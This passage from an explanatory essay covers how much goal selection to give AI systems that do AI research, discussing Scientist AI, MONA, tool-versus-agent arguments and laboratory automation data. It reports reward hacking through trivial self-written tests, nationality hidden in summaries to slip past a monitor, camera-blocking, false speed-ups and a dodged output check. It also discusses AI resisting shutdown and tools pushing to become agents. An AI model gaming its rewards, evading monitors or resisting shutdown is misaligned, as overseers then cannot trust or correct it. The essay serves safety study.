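Perfect training would produce the posterior, which has no stake in any outcome. Real training stops short of that, and many imperfect predictors fit the data about equally well. Some of them might underestimate harm in exactly the answers that together let a harmful plan past the guardrail. The safety argument is meant to show that training is very unlikely to produce such a predictor.

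Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into bands by training loss, which measures their distance from the posterior. Their main theorem multiplies two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and the most that training can increase such a share. The product is an upper limit on the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor. An appendix gives a finer version for a single band B at training step t:

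chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ exp[K_B(t) + K_B^μ + log N_H(B) − d_B Ψ_B]

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| K_B(t) | How far training has concentrated on dangerous predictors because they happen to share features that the training program responds to, such as the size of their gradients |
| K_B^μ | How far the random starting point already favours dangerous predictors, compared with a neutral spread over the band |
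| log N_H(B) | The logarithm of the number of different error patterns that would let the harm through |
| d_B Ψ_B | How rare any one of those patterns is. Roughly, d_B counts the independent ways in which predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ_B is the rarity that each of them contributes |

With invented values of 20, 10, 15 and 100, the exponent is 20 + 10 + 15 − 100 = −55, and the bound is about 10⁻²⁴. If the last term falls to 40, the exponent becomes +5 and the bound is about 148, which gives no information because a probability can't exceed 1. A dangerous predictor could still be unlikely, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

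Bengio and colleagues expect the last term to dominate, because the number of questions a predictor can answer is astronomically large, while the other terms should depend on the much smaller number of errors that the harm requires. They use a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate how rarely a predictor would make all of those errors. In the example, severe harm to 100 users requires 100 wrong safety judgements per user, and one predictor in a hundred makes any given one of these errors. If the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence.

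The real rarity could be very different, because neural networks generalise. One mistaken assumption, for example that flattery never hurts anyone, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If one predictor in a hundred learns that assumption, the dangerous share is 10⁻² instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The appendix allows for something like this, since the rarity term can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions where predictors vary freely without much change in loss. Bengio and colleagues offer the partial reply that training must include questions about harm and penalises answers that conflict with one another or with the evidence, so a widespread error should incur a large penalty. That is persuasive where the data contain plenty of evidence about flattery and its effects, but it would take tests on trained networks to find out whether it holds for the harms people most worry about.

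Consequence-invariant training affects only K_B(t). If training rewarded predictors for their effects on the world, it could directly select dangerous ones, and there would be no reason to expect K_B(t) to stay small. Without such rewards, any concentration on dangerous predictors has to come from accidental correlation. This is a good reason to expect a smaller K_B(t), but it doesn't determine the value. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that no one can directly compute the two quantities in the main theorem in practice. They propose searching for dangerous predictors within narrow loss bands, which could refute the claim that they are rare but could not establish it.

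The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. This is a large omission for AI research because a flawed training method can spread widely.

The case for Scientist AI is so far mostly theoretical, since the 2026 work consists of proofs and informal arguments and leaves empirical validation for later. It lists what contextualisation must achieve but gives no algorithm for doing it across the very large body of text required. The design also calls for training the predictor from scratch, which would make a full-scale trial expensive. As a cheaper experiment, Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting an existing model to the new data and objective and testing whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

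### Rewarding foresight instead of results

MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", changes current practice less and already has experimental results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues developed it at Google DeepMind to prevent multi-step reward hacking (*MONA*, 2025).

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, up to the end of the task. An early step that makes later cheating easier therefore gets credit for the cheating. MONA credits a step only with its immediate reward, r, and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task:

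ordinary training, step 1: r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …
MONA, step 1: r₁ + approval₁

The agent can still learn long plans because the overseer looks ahead, but the agent has no incentive to learn plans whose steps make no sense to the overseer.

The coding experiment is a small version of a problem from the research cycle, where a system that writes its own test of progress can end up choosing the measure. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. A fixed copy of the same model checked whether the tests were correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote a program. Its score was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds. Both methods received the same rewards,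 but only ordinary training let the program's score influence how the model learned to write tests.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained with the ordinary method was cheating blatantly. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, always with the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorts. The ordinary model earned more reward, but the MONA model did better on separate, high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

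In an example with invented scores, good tests and trivial tests each score 0.1 for correctness, and the program passes 70 per cent of the good tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the pass rate to the correctness score, so it favours the trivial tests, which total 1.1 (0.1 + 1), over the good ones, which total 0.8 (0.1 + 0.7). MONA favours neither because it leaves out the pass rate, leaving both types of test at 0.1.

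Gemini already solved such programming problems well, so the prompt told it to be a "bad programmer" and write an incorrect solution, which gave training something to improve. Farquhar and colleagues believe the prompt affected what the model tried. The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism works. Deployed coding agents do hack their rewards, but the experiment gives little indication of how often a strong model would cheat without that prompt.

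A model can still cheat within a single step. In the same set-up, it could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Training also rewards a MONA agent for steps that look good to the overseer, so Yudkowsky's worry about persuasion applies to it.

MONA works only if approval is based on predicted results rather than observed ones. In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its own summaries. Nationality perfectly predicted which decision earned the reward, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. A model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points per decision. Under ordinary training, the model beat that figure by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones. Under MONA, it levelled off at roughly 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues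 then had a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used the result as the approval score. The hidden signals returned, even though the model was still trained to optimise only one step at a time.

### The cost of steps that people understand

The obvious way to judge an idea in AI research is to try it, and MONA permits this within a step. A laboratory could treat a small training run as one step and use its result as the immediate reward. Longer steps let an agent discover methods nobody foresaw, but they also give it more room to cheat unnoticed. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

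Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can reduce performance. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have had difficulty learning that move because the people who would have had to approve it didn't foresee its value. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA loses no performance if the overseer has perfect foresight, and that it does at least as well as an expert if approval reflects what would happen when the expert took over. The second guarantee is more useful for research, since perfect foresight would make much of the research unnecessary. In 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems and recommended better monitoring first.

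*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tasks that require gathering information over several rounds. Transformers rewarded for the final outcome behaved much as the best long-range plan would, while those rewarded for immediate progress behaved much like a rule that looks one step ahead. Guidance at every step did no harm as long as the best policy for the final outcome stayed the best policy overall. The paper did not test MONA, but its results suggest that planning is lost when training ignores the final outcome. In MONA, the overseer's foresight has to make up for that loss.

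*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested MONA with an overseer that is itself a trained model. In the task, taken from the original MONA work, an agent should push one box into a hole on a four-by-four grid, and a camera ends the task when it detects this. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera. In the original team's released data, ordinary training produced this cheating 91.5 per cent of the time. MONA with an ideal overseer never did, and its agent behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath's best run with a learned overseer also showed no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the low figure may reflect short training more than any defect in learned overseers.

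### Whether the scaffold brings agency back

A MONA agent still acts and still has a stake in the overseer's approval of its current step. It would fail the condition for consequence-invariant training, which forbids rewarding a system even for the predicted effects of its outputs. Scientist AI is less of an agent, so it faces a harder objection, that research requires action. Someone has to run an optimiser to find out whether it works. Researchers also look things up, write code and choose each experiment based on the last. A system that only answers questions might perform worse than one that does all this, especially if, as Gwern argues, agents also learn better than tools.

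Bengio and colleagues reply that a research system can act even though its predictor does not. The scaffold carries out the searches and experiments, following explicit criteria that people can audit. The predictor receives the results only as context for the current question, and new documents first go through contextualisation. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, its success should be measured by closeness to the posterior, not by effects on the world. In their 2025 proposal, they also argued that probabilities are enough to design good experiments, without reinforcement learning.

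A standard way to do this is to choose the experiment that should reduce uncertainty most. Suppose the predictor gives a 50 per cent chance that cleaner data explains a model's improvement. A large experiment would come out positive 90 per cent of the time if that is true and 10 per cent of the time if it isn't. For a small experiment, the figures are 60 and 40 per cent. If one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, the expected gains are:

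large experiment: 0.53 bits for 100 hours of computing
small experiment: 0.03 bits for 2 hours of computing

The large experiment yields far more information in total, but the small one yields nearly three times as much per hour. The predictor's probabilities do not determine which one to run, so the scaffold needs a rule for choosing, and whoever writes that rule decides what counts as good research. Self-fulfilling forecasts require a similar choice. If forecasts of 30 and 70 per cent would each be accurate if published, the scaffold affects the outcome by choosing which one to publish. Bengio and colleagues would let it choose the forecast with less predicted harm.

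The reply therefore moves goal selection into code rather than removing it. This has an important advantage, because people can read, argue about and change an objective in code, whereas an objective in a network's weights may be invisible. If the code is set to end the project after 500 hours, the project ends, and the predictor's training has not rewarded it for preventing that.

However, people can write a bad objective into the scaffold. A short program could ask the predictor which action would most increase a laboratory's share of the world's computing power, carry out that action, and repeat. This program would be Karnofsky's agent with an honest predictor calculating Action A, and the predictor's accuracy would make the agent more effective. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not stop anyone from using the predictor in an agent, and they leave the safety of such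 agents to future work. The scaffold may also consult a separate, untrusted agent and use the predictor only to check its proposals. That agent could introduce a lasting goal into the system.

Audits are most useful when the objective is narrow. A scaffold with a fixed question and a fixed test only chooses steps. If someone adds an instruction to study whatever would improve AI most, the scaffold also chooses objectives, and the change may take one line. An auditor can read that line without being able to foresee the projects it will lead to. Wei Dai's worry that a bounded request to a planning service can produce a dangerous plan then applies to each project. The guardrail would have to catch the dangerous parts using a definition of harm that people wrote beforehand. It assesses one release at a time, and Bengio and colleagues warn that many individually acceptable releases could add up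 to an unacceptable risk.

Repeated rounds of research create another difficulty, because each predictor can influence the data used to train its successor. Its answers affect which experiments the scaffold runs, and the results can enter the next dataset. Training in any one round does not reward this influence, which is a safeguard. But the argument also assumes that no one has selected the data to steer the result, so it does not cover deliberate manipulation. A laboratory could guard against gradual drift by choosing some experiments without consulting the predictor and checking whether their results agree with the rest.

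## Whether freedom to act makes a system more capable

Scientist AI answers questions and leaves searches and experiments to a scaffold. How much capability this precaution sacrifices depends on whether a system can become just as intelligent without acting. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that acting is part of how a system learns. Besides making the economic argument that customers prefer software that finishes the job, Gwern argues that agents will be better than tools even at inference and prediction, the work tools are meant to do.

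### An agent can do whatever a tool can

Gwern begins with what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer, as a tool does, so it matches the tool when acting doesn't help and can do better when it does.

Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn where acting is useless and works for long enough to benefit from exploring. The proof also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but developers get whatever their training finds, and a wider range of behaviour is harder to search. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build, can need much more computing to train, and sometimes use data less efficiently. In practice, the advantage of agents depends on how much choosing can improve results, and he finds such improvements at five levels.

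| Level | What the system chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A single calculation | Which parts of the input to work on, and for how long | A translation network returns to an ambiguous word |
| Training | Which examples to study next, and how far to adjust the weights | A network spends more time on examples it gets wrong |
| Data | Which new examples to request | A network with 99 dog photos and one cat photo asks for cats |
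| Design | The network's settings and structure | A search program picks the number of layers |
| The environment | Which action or experiment to try | A Go program tries moves that no human game contains |

Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce the amount needed. Suppose a training method fails once some setting passes a critical value, which lies in one of 1,024 equal intervals. Finding that interval by testing random values would take around a thousand tests, because most would fall far from the critical value and add no information. Repeatedly testing the middle of the range that must still contain the critical value takes ten. Gwern cites theoretical results of the same form, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

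Some problems give a passive learner almost nothing to learn from. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a record of random movements contains almost no successes. But an agent that chooses its own movements can repeat its most promising attempt with small variations until one works. AlphaGo learned to play at a professional level by predicting human moves, but it had to play against itself to become superhuman.

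Gwern's definition of "action" is so broad that it weakens this evidence. A translation program that attends to one word more than another is still a tool. A search program can design a better network that is itself a tool, as in Drexler's scheme. Most of the five levels show that a person or program should be making choices during development. Only the last requires a system that acts outside the computer, and even there a person can sometimes carry out the action.

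### Testing 64 training recipes

A laboratory has 64 recipes for training a model and wants the one that gives the lowest error after 32 units of computing. Running every recipe to the end takes 64 × 32 = 2,048 units. It could instead run all 64 briefly, keep the better half, double the length of the runs, and repeat.

| Round | Recipes | Units per recipe | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
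| 2 | 32 | 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 6 | 2 | 32 | 64 |
| Total | | | 384 |

This uses less than a fifth as many units, even if every run starts from scratch. If the surviving runs continue from where they stopped, the total falls to 224 units. The laboratory could also use the original 2,048 units for a wider search, starting with 256 recipes and giving the last two 128 units each.

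At the first cut, the method discards any recipe that starts slowly, even one that would finish best, so it is only as good as short runs are at predicting long ones. It is still a fair example of what Gwern has in mind, because each result determines what to compute next, and a system that can't make those choices needs more than five times as much compute.

The procedure selects actions, in this case which recipes to continue, but its goal never changes. Someone decided beforehand that low error was the goal, that 32 units was a fair test, and that the computing should go to training recipes. The search ends after the sixth round. The procedure therefore reaches only the second of the five degrees of goal selection. The saving is a good argument for letting a system select actions, but it doesn't yet support letting a system select goals.

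There are only five cuts, so a tool could list the better half each time and an engineer could approve the list. The case for an agent is therefore not strong here. The laboratory would still save as much computing, but it would spend some hours waiting for approval. Approval becomes impractical when there are millions of decisions, as when a system picks its training examples one by one.

### Systems that choose their own problems

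The case for goal selection needs a different kind of evidence, showing that a system does better when it also chooses what to work on. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closest to making this case in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They call a system open-ended if its output stays both novel and learnable for some observer. Output is novel if, however much the observer has seen, something less predictable is still to come, and learnable if seeing more of the earlier output makes the later output easier to predict. Television static is not novel, because once the observer knows it is random there is nothing more to find out. A television that jumps between unrelated channels is not learnable.

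A language model trained on a fixed body of text is not open-ended by this definition, because an observer who had modelled the text would eventually stop being surprised. Hughes and colleagues think more text alone won't change this. Discovery means adjusting to what one has just found, and people seldom record that process well enough for a model to learn it from existing text.

An open-ended system in this sense can have a fixed goal. The paper's first example is AlphaGo, which kept producing strategies that surprised experts while pursuing a single goal, winning at Go. But AlphaGo's discoveries are limited to Go. One route Hughes and colleagues suggest for broader discovery is an agent that sets its own goals, so that the sequence of goals keeps producing new experience.

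Their best evidence is an earlier program called POET, which trains a population of agents, each on its own terrain, while altering the terrains and sometimes moving agents between them. Some agents eventually crossed terrains that agents could not learn to cross through direct training on them. They learned the necessary skills on other problems, which a system told to master only the hardest terrain would have had no reason to attempt. This is good evidence for letting a system choose sub-problems, but weaker evidence for anything beyond that, because people wrote the rule POET uses to pick terrains, and POET stops producing new challenges once the agents can cross every terrain the format allows.

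Language models can now do something similar. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model invent programming puzzles and then solve them, with a Python interpreter checking the answers. If the model solves a share s of its attempts at a puzzle, the reward for inventing that puzzle is

0 if s = 0 or s = 1
1 − s otherwise

With eight attempts, a puzzle solved once earns 0.875 and one solved four times earns 0.5. Puzzles solved every time or never earn nothing, so the puzzles get harder as the model improves. The best version used no human-written problems, yet it beat comparable models trained on tens of thousands of curated examples by an average of 1.8 points on mathematics and programming. The gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion weights to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

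Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, examined the two smaller models and concluded that the part that invents puzzles is critical to the improvement. They also found that the original model, given many attempts at each problem, solved at least as many problems as the self-taught one. Self-chosen puzzles made the model more reliable without clearly extending what it could solve. When they changed the reward to favour puzzles that the model solves half the time, accuracy fell by 2 per cent.

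Later systems give the model more control over its own training. In *SCOPE* (2026), the model writes both the tasks and the criteria for marking them. This training improved short factual answers by 7.8 to 13.8 points, more than training on about 9,000 curated prompts did. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training a model to construct its own training tasks, with rewards for tasks that were difficult and correct. The paper calls this ability "far from perfect", and a separate agent inspects the tasks for errors and for ways to cheat. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, finds that in most methods the model either invents tasks in an environment that people have fixed or builds environments around tasks that people supply.

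There is decent evidence that systems learn more when they choose their own sub-problems, and some evidence that they can usefully write their own measures. SCOPE has reached the fourth degree of goal selection, but only for exercises, because people still chose its four types of task. None of these experiments required a goal that outlasts the training run. Absolute Zero's puzzle-maker is trained to score well on a two-line formula that its developers wrote, and they can end the run at any time.

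Choosing goals may help more in research than in solving puzzles. *Reinforcement learning agency and taste* argues that long-term research taste depends on how much control an agent has over its exploration before anyone gives it feedback. On that view, a system that only works on assigned questions would never become more than a competent assistant. This is plausible, since a scientist who never chose a problem would presumably be bad at choosing them, but it supports giving a system practice at choosing, not a lasting aim. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge a drawback, which is that no one has solved how to direct an open-ended system towards any objective without losing the open-endedness. Such systems often have no clear objective to adjust and are unpredictable by design.

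### A tool's plan to become an agent

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a laboratory that builds only tools may still end up with agents, because the tools recommend them. When someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources, those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable thing its owner has. For almost any goal, then, a very good plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step might not be explicit in the plan, which could create the agent as a side effect or merely lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

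The argument requires only a planner that ranks plans by how well they work and includes its own further use among the options. Despite the title, the tool doesn't have to want anything. The recipe search is a harmless example. If asked for the fastest way to find the best recipe, a good planner would suggest running the cuts itself, because that removes five waits for an engineer.

One commenter objected that a tool instructed to make a million paperclips and then stop would not create an agent that keeps making them, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits only the suggesting. Wei Dai's worry about bounded planning services is the same, except that here the dangerous part of the plan is the planner itself. The objection still has some force, because the goal can have an end point as well as the planning. An agent whose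 goal is to run the recipe search for 384 units is finished once it has used them.

Armstrong acknowledged that he had only a toy example and that finding out how far it generalises would be a much longer project. A planner that works from a fixed list of options, such as a route-finder, will never propose that it be given more freedom to act, but a language model that writes plans in plain English easily could. The person reading the plan would often have good reason to agree.

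### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ties capability more closely to goals in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). To finish a long project, a system has to notice unforeseen obstacles, find ways round them and turn back towards the same target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about feelings. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. Soares thinks it would be close to a contradiction for a system to succeed at long tasks without behaving like this.

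The recipe search shows why a long task is hard to script in advance. After the first round, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of 32 survivors, and a script would need an instruction for each. A rule that responds to results as they arrive takes only a few lines. Real projects need responses that nobody can reduce to a simple rule, so they need something that keeps reasoning about the target throughout the work.

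Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that the target a system pursues so stubbornly need not be the one its developers trained it on. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they ended up wanting good meals and friends who admire them, and they invented contraception. If training produces a general ability to overcome obstacles in pursuit of an unintended target, an attempt to shut the system down would be another obstacle for it to overcome.

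The first claim is hard to dispute if one accepts the definition, but the definition covers both persistence within an assigned task and having a target that stays the same whatever the prompt. A language model that receives a target in its prompt and works around every difficulty in reaching it wants that target in the behaviourist sense, yet with a different prompt it would work just as hard for something else. A bounded goal is enough for this kind of persistence. The danger comes from a target that doesn't change with the prompt, and being good at long tasks doesn't by itself show that a system has one. The persistence can also come from a person who puts a new question to a tool after every setback.

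A later review printed beneath the essay accepts the link between long tasks and wanting but lists three ways to escape the danger. A system might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its other aims when they conflict. Developers might shape what it wants so that turning on them never looks attractive, an idea close to MONA's, though the reviewer doubts that it is practical. Or people might decline to build systems that carry out long projects alone. Keeping goal selection separate from capability improvement relies on this third option, which makes systems less capable in the way Soares describes.

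### The intelligence forklift

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak points out that a weak person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter. The strength belongs to the combination of person and forklift, and the forklift has no plans of its own. Barak thinks a language model can supply intelligence in the same way, to a person or to another AI system.

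Barak's evidence was that developers used the vast majority of their computing to train models to predict how existing text continues. He elsewhere put the share at 99.9 per cent. Everything that turned the model into a chatbot or an agent was a light adapter on top. Prediction was also more practical, because a model can learn something from every word, whereas an agent has to act and wait for a reward, which would be impractical to repeat trillions of times.

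Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, so he and Gwern disagree less than it seems. He expects specialisation, with large static models doing most of the work and agents directing them. If he is right, this division offers a natural way to separate capability improvement from goal selection. Most work on capability would go into building better predictors, which need no goals, and a thin outer layer would do the acting. Barak himself drew a different conclusion. Because many agents can use the same model, he thought a world of competing agents more likely than one dominated by a single system, though not necessarily safer.

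### Reasoning models since 2024

The figures behind Barak's argument have since changed. In 2024 laboratories began to release reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 all used the same underlying predictive model, GPT-4o, so eighteen months of progress came from later training. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits this shift with dramatic gains in hard mathematics and in software engineering by agents. *Introducing Composer 1.5*, from the company Cursor, reports that training its programming agent after the predictive stage used more computing than the predictive stage itself, and that performance was still climbing, so the adapter is no longer light, at least for that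 model.

Much of the computing could still go into bringing out what the model had already learned from prediction. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before a short period of reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the stronger position that prediction sets a limit on performance that later training can't raise.

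The strong form of the claim looks overstated. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of many sizes to predict human chess moves, then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, the rewards strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, they could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent, though they also reinforced some wrong ones. Models that were better at prediction also did better after reinforcement learning, which is Barak's point. But for a model with 20 million weights, the best share of computing to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as total computing increased.

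*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Reinforcement learning can only reward a complete solution if the model sometimes produces one. In experiments with three small language models, some models could carry out every step of a task reliably but still failed to improve, because they never combined the steps during training. After a modest number of examples of combining steps, reinforcement learning produced large gains. The benefit of acting therefore depends on what the model can already do, and prediction, or some other training on examples, first has to make the model able to succeed occasionally.

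Greater reliability also matters as much as other kinds of capability. If every step in a 50-step project has to succeed, a model that gets 90 per cent of steps right finishes the project about one time in 200. At 99 per cent, it finishes six times in ten. Attempting a problem 64 times and keeping the right answer can replace some of the training for reliability, but only where a checker can recognise the right answer, which is not possible in much of research.

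Reinforcement learning therefore supports Gwern over Barak on whether acting improves intelligence, since the system learns from its own attempts. It is much weaker evidence that choosing its own goals makes a system more capable. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, people chose the puzzles and the system was rewarded for solving them correctly. A laboratory would lose a great deal by giving up such training. If it kept the training and continued to set the objectives, it would lose mainly the discoveries that depend on working on problems nobody had thought to assign.

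## Who sets the goals in AI research today

Roughly speaking, systems that learn by acting now do much of the research work at the large AI laboratories, while people decide what the research is for. *Technical primer*, a guide to AI research automation that the UK government's AI Security Institute published on 30 November 2026, describes agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

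Of the five degrees of goal selection, laboratories have handed AI much of the first two and part of the third, and have kept the fourth. There is plenty of evidence on how much work AI does, most of it from the laboratories themselves, but much less on how well AI would choose objectives.

### Carrying out assigned work

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reports that as of May Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code being added to the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

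Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Simple arithmetic shows how large the gap could be. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and the other half reading, discussing and deciding what to try. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, a week's work takes

½ + ½ ÷ 8 = 0.56 weeks

and research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant code would only double the pace, unless AI also took over some of the other half. The work that stays slow includes choosing the questions, so the more of the rest AI does, the more of a researcher's day goes into goal selection.

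An outside estimate of the overall effect is close to that figure, though it measures something broader. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

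OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. Before June, people had still put in more hours than agents. The median researcher, ranked by usage, used more than $600 worth of agent time a day at the company's public prices. These figures don't measure output, and the agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

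OpenAI sorted what its agents wrote into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were writing more in every category, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of what they wrote.

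OpenAI's count of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, is the most direct published evidence that agents at a leading laboratory do little goal selection. This evidence is weaker than it looks because an agent can propose next quarter's objective in one sentence, while the code that carries it out may run to thousands of pages. Even if researchers adopted every such proposal, planning would still be a minimal share of the tokens. A better measure would be how often people adopt an objective that an agent suggested, but OpenAI gives no figure for that.

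In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research Claude performs. Anthropic says Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and documents and grouped them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated on over 90 per cent of the work, and none reached AL5.

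Claude rated its own role, which is a reason for caution about the exact figure. But a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is too large to dismiss for that reason, provided that Anthropic used the same rating method in both months. "Leads" refers to carrying out a task that has already been set. Someone still writes the high-level prompt, so Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research by this measure while people chose every objective.

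### Searching towards a fixed score

AI does best where people have set the goal and a computer can score the result. Anthropic runs a small test of this kind on each new model. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

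AIDE2, which the start-up Weco released in July 2026, applies the same kind of search to an AI agent. An inner agent runs experiments automatically, and an outer agent tries to make the inner one better at running them.

1. The outer agent proposes a change to the inner agent's code, such as a new tool or different instructions.
2. The changed inner agent works through a set of benchmark tasks.
3. The program compares its score with that of the existing version.
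4. If the new version scores better, it stays and the next round builds on it. Otherwise the change is dropped.

In Weco's AIDE2, the outer agent may change how the inner agent works, but it may not change the benchmarks or decide that a different quality matters more. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese review of work on AI self-improvement, reports that after eight days the inner agent outperformed a version that human engineers had been tuning for two years. The review also points out that people still set the goals, tests and budget in such systems. Weco claims only the first of three levels of recursive self-improvement for AIDE2. The outer agent makes the inner agent better at experiments, and the process would be fully recursive if the improved agent could then take over the outer agent's job and do that better too.

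*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), lists several other systems that divide the work in the same way. In autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model, and each attempt is scored on a fixed measure of training loss or efficiency. The Darwin Gödel Machine maintains a branching archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and selects which ones to keep by their results on two standard programming tests. Even in this system, the agents cannot change some parts of the search process.

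All these systems work at the second degree of goal selection, choosing steps towards a fixed measure. They show that a program can improve AI agents, and even rewrite its own code, without choosing what counts as an improvement. This supports Drexler's claim that improving AI requires no open-ended goal, at least where an automatic score is available.

People who write the scoring measure keep control of the goal only if the agent can't access that measure. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, AIDE2 produced some false speed-ups, and the Darwin Gödel Machine found ways around a check for made-up output. Hidden tests and private scoring worked better against this than prompts telling the agents not to cheat.

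### Designing the experiments

In a larger project, which Anthropic reported in April 2026, agents built on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap, compared with about 23 per cent for two human researchers who worked for about a week.

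People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, the people would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4. However, the agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 worth of computing, whereas two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours. The result also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

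The agents chose sub-problems and methods well here, where they had a reliable measure of their progress. Much of AI research has no such measure until late in a project, and the agents have done much worse on that kind of work.

### Inventing a method

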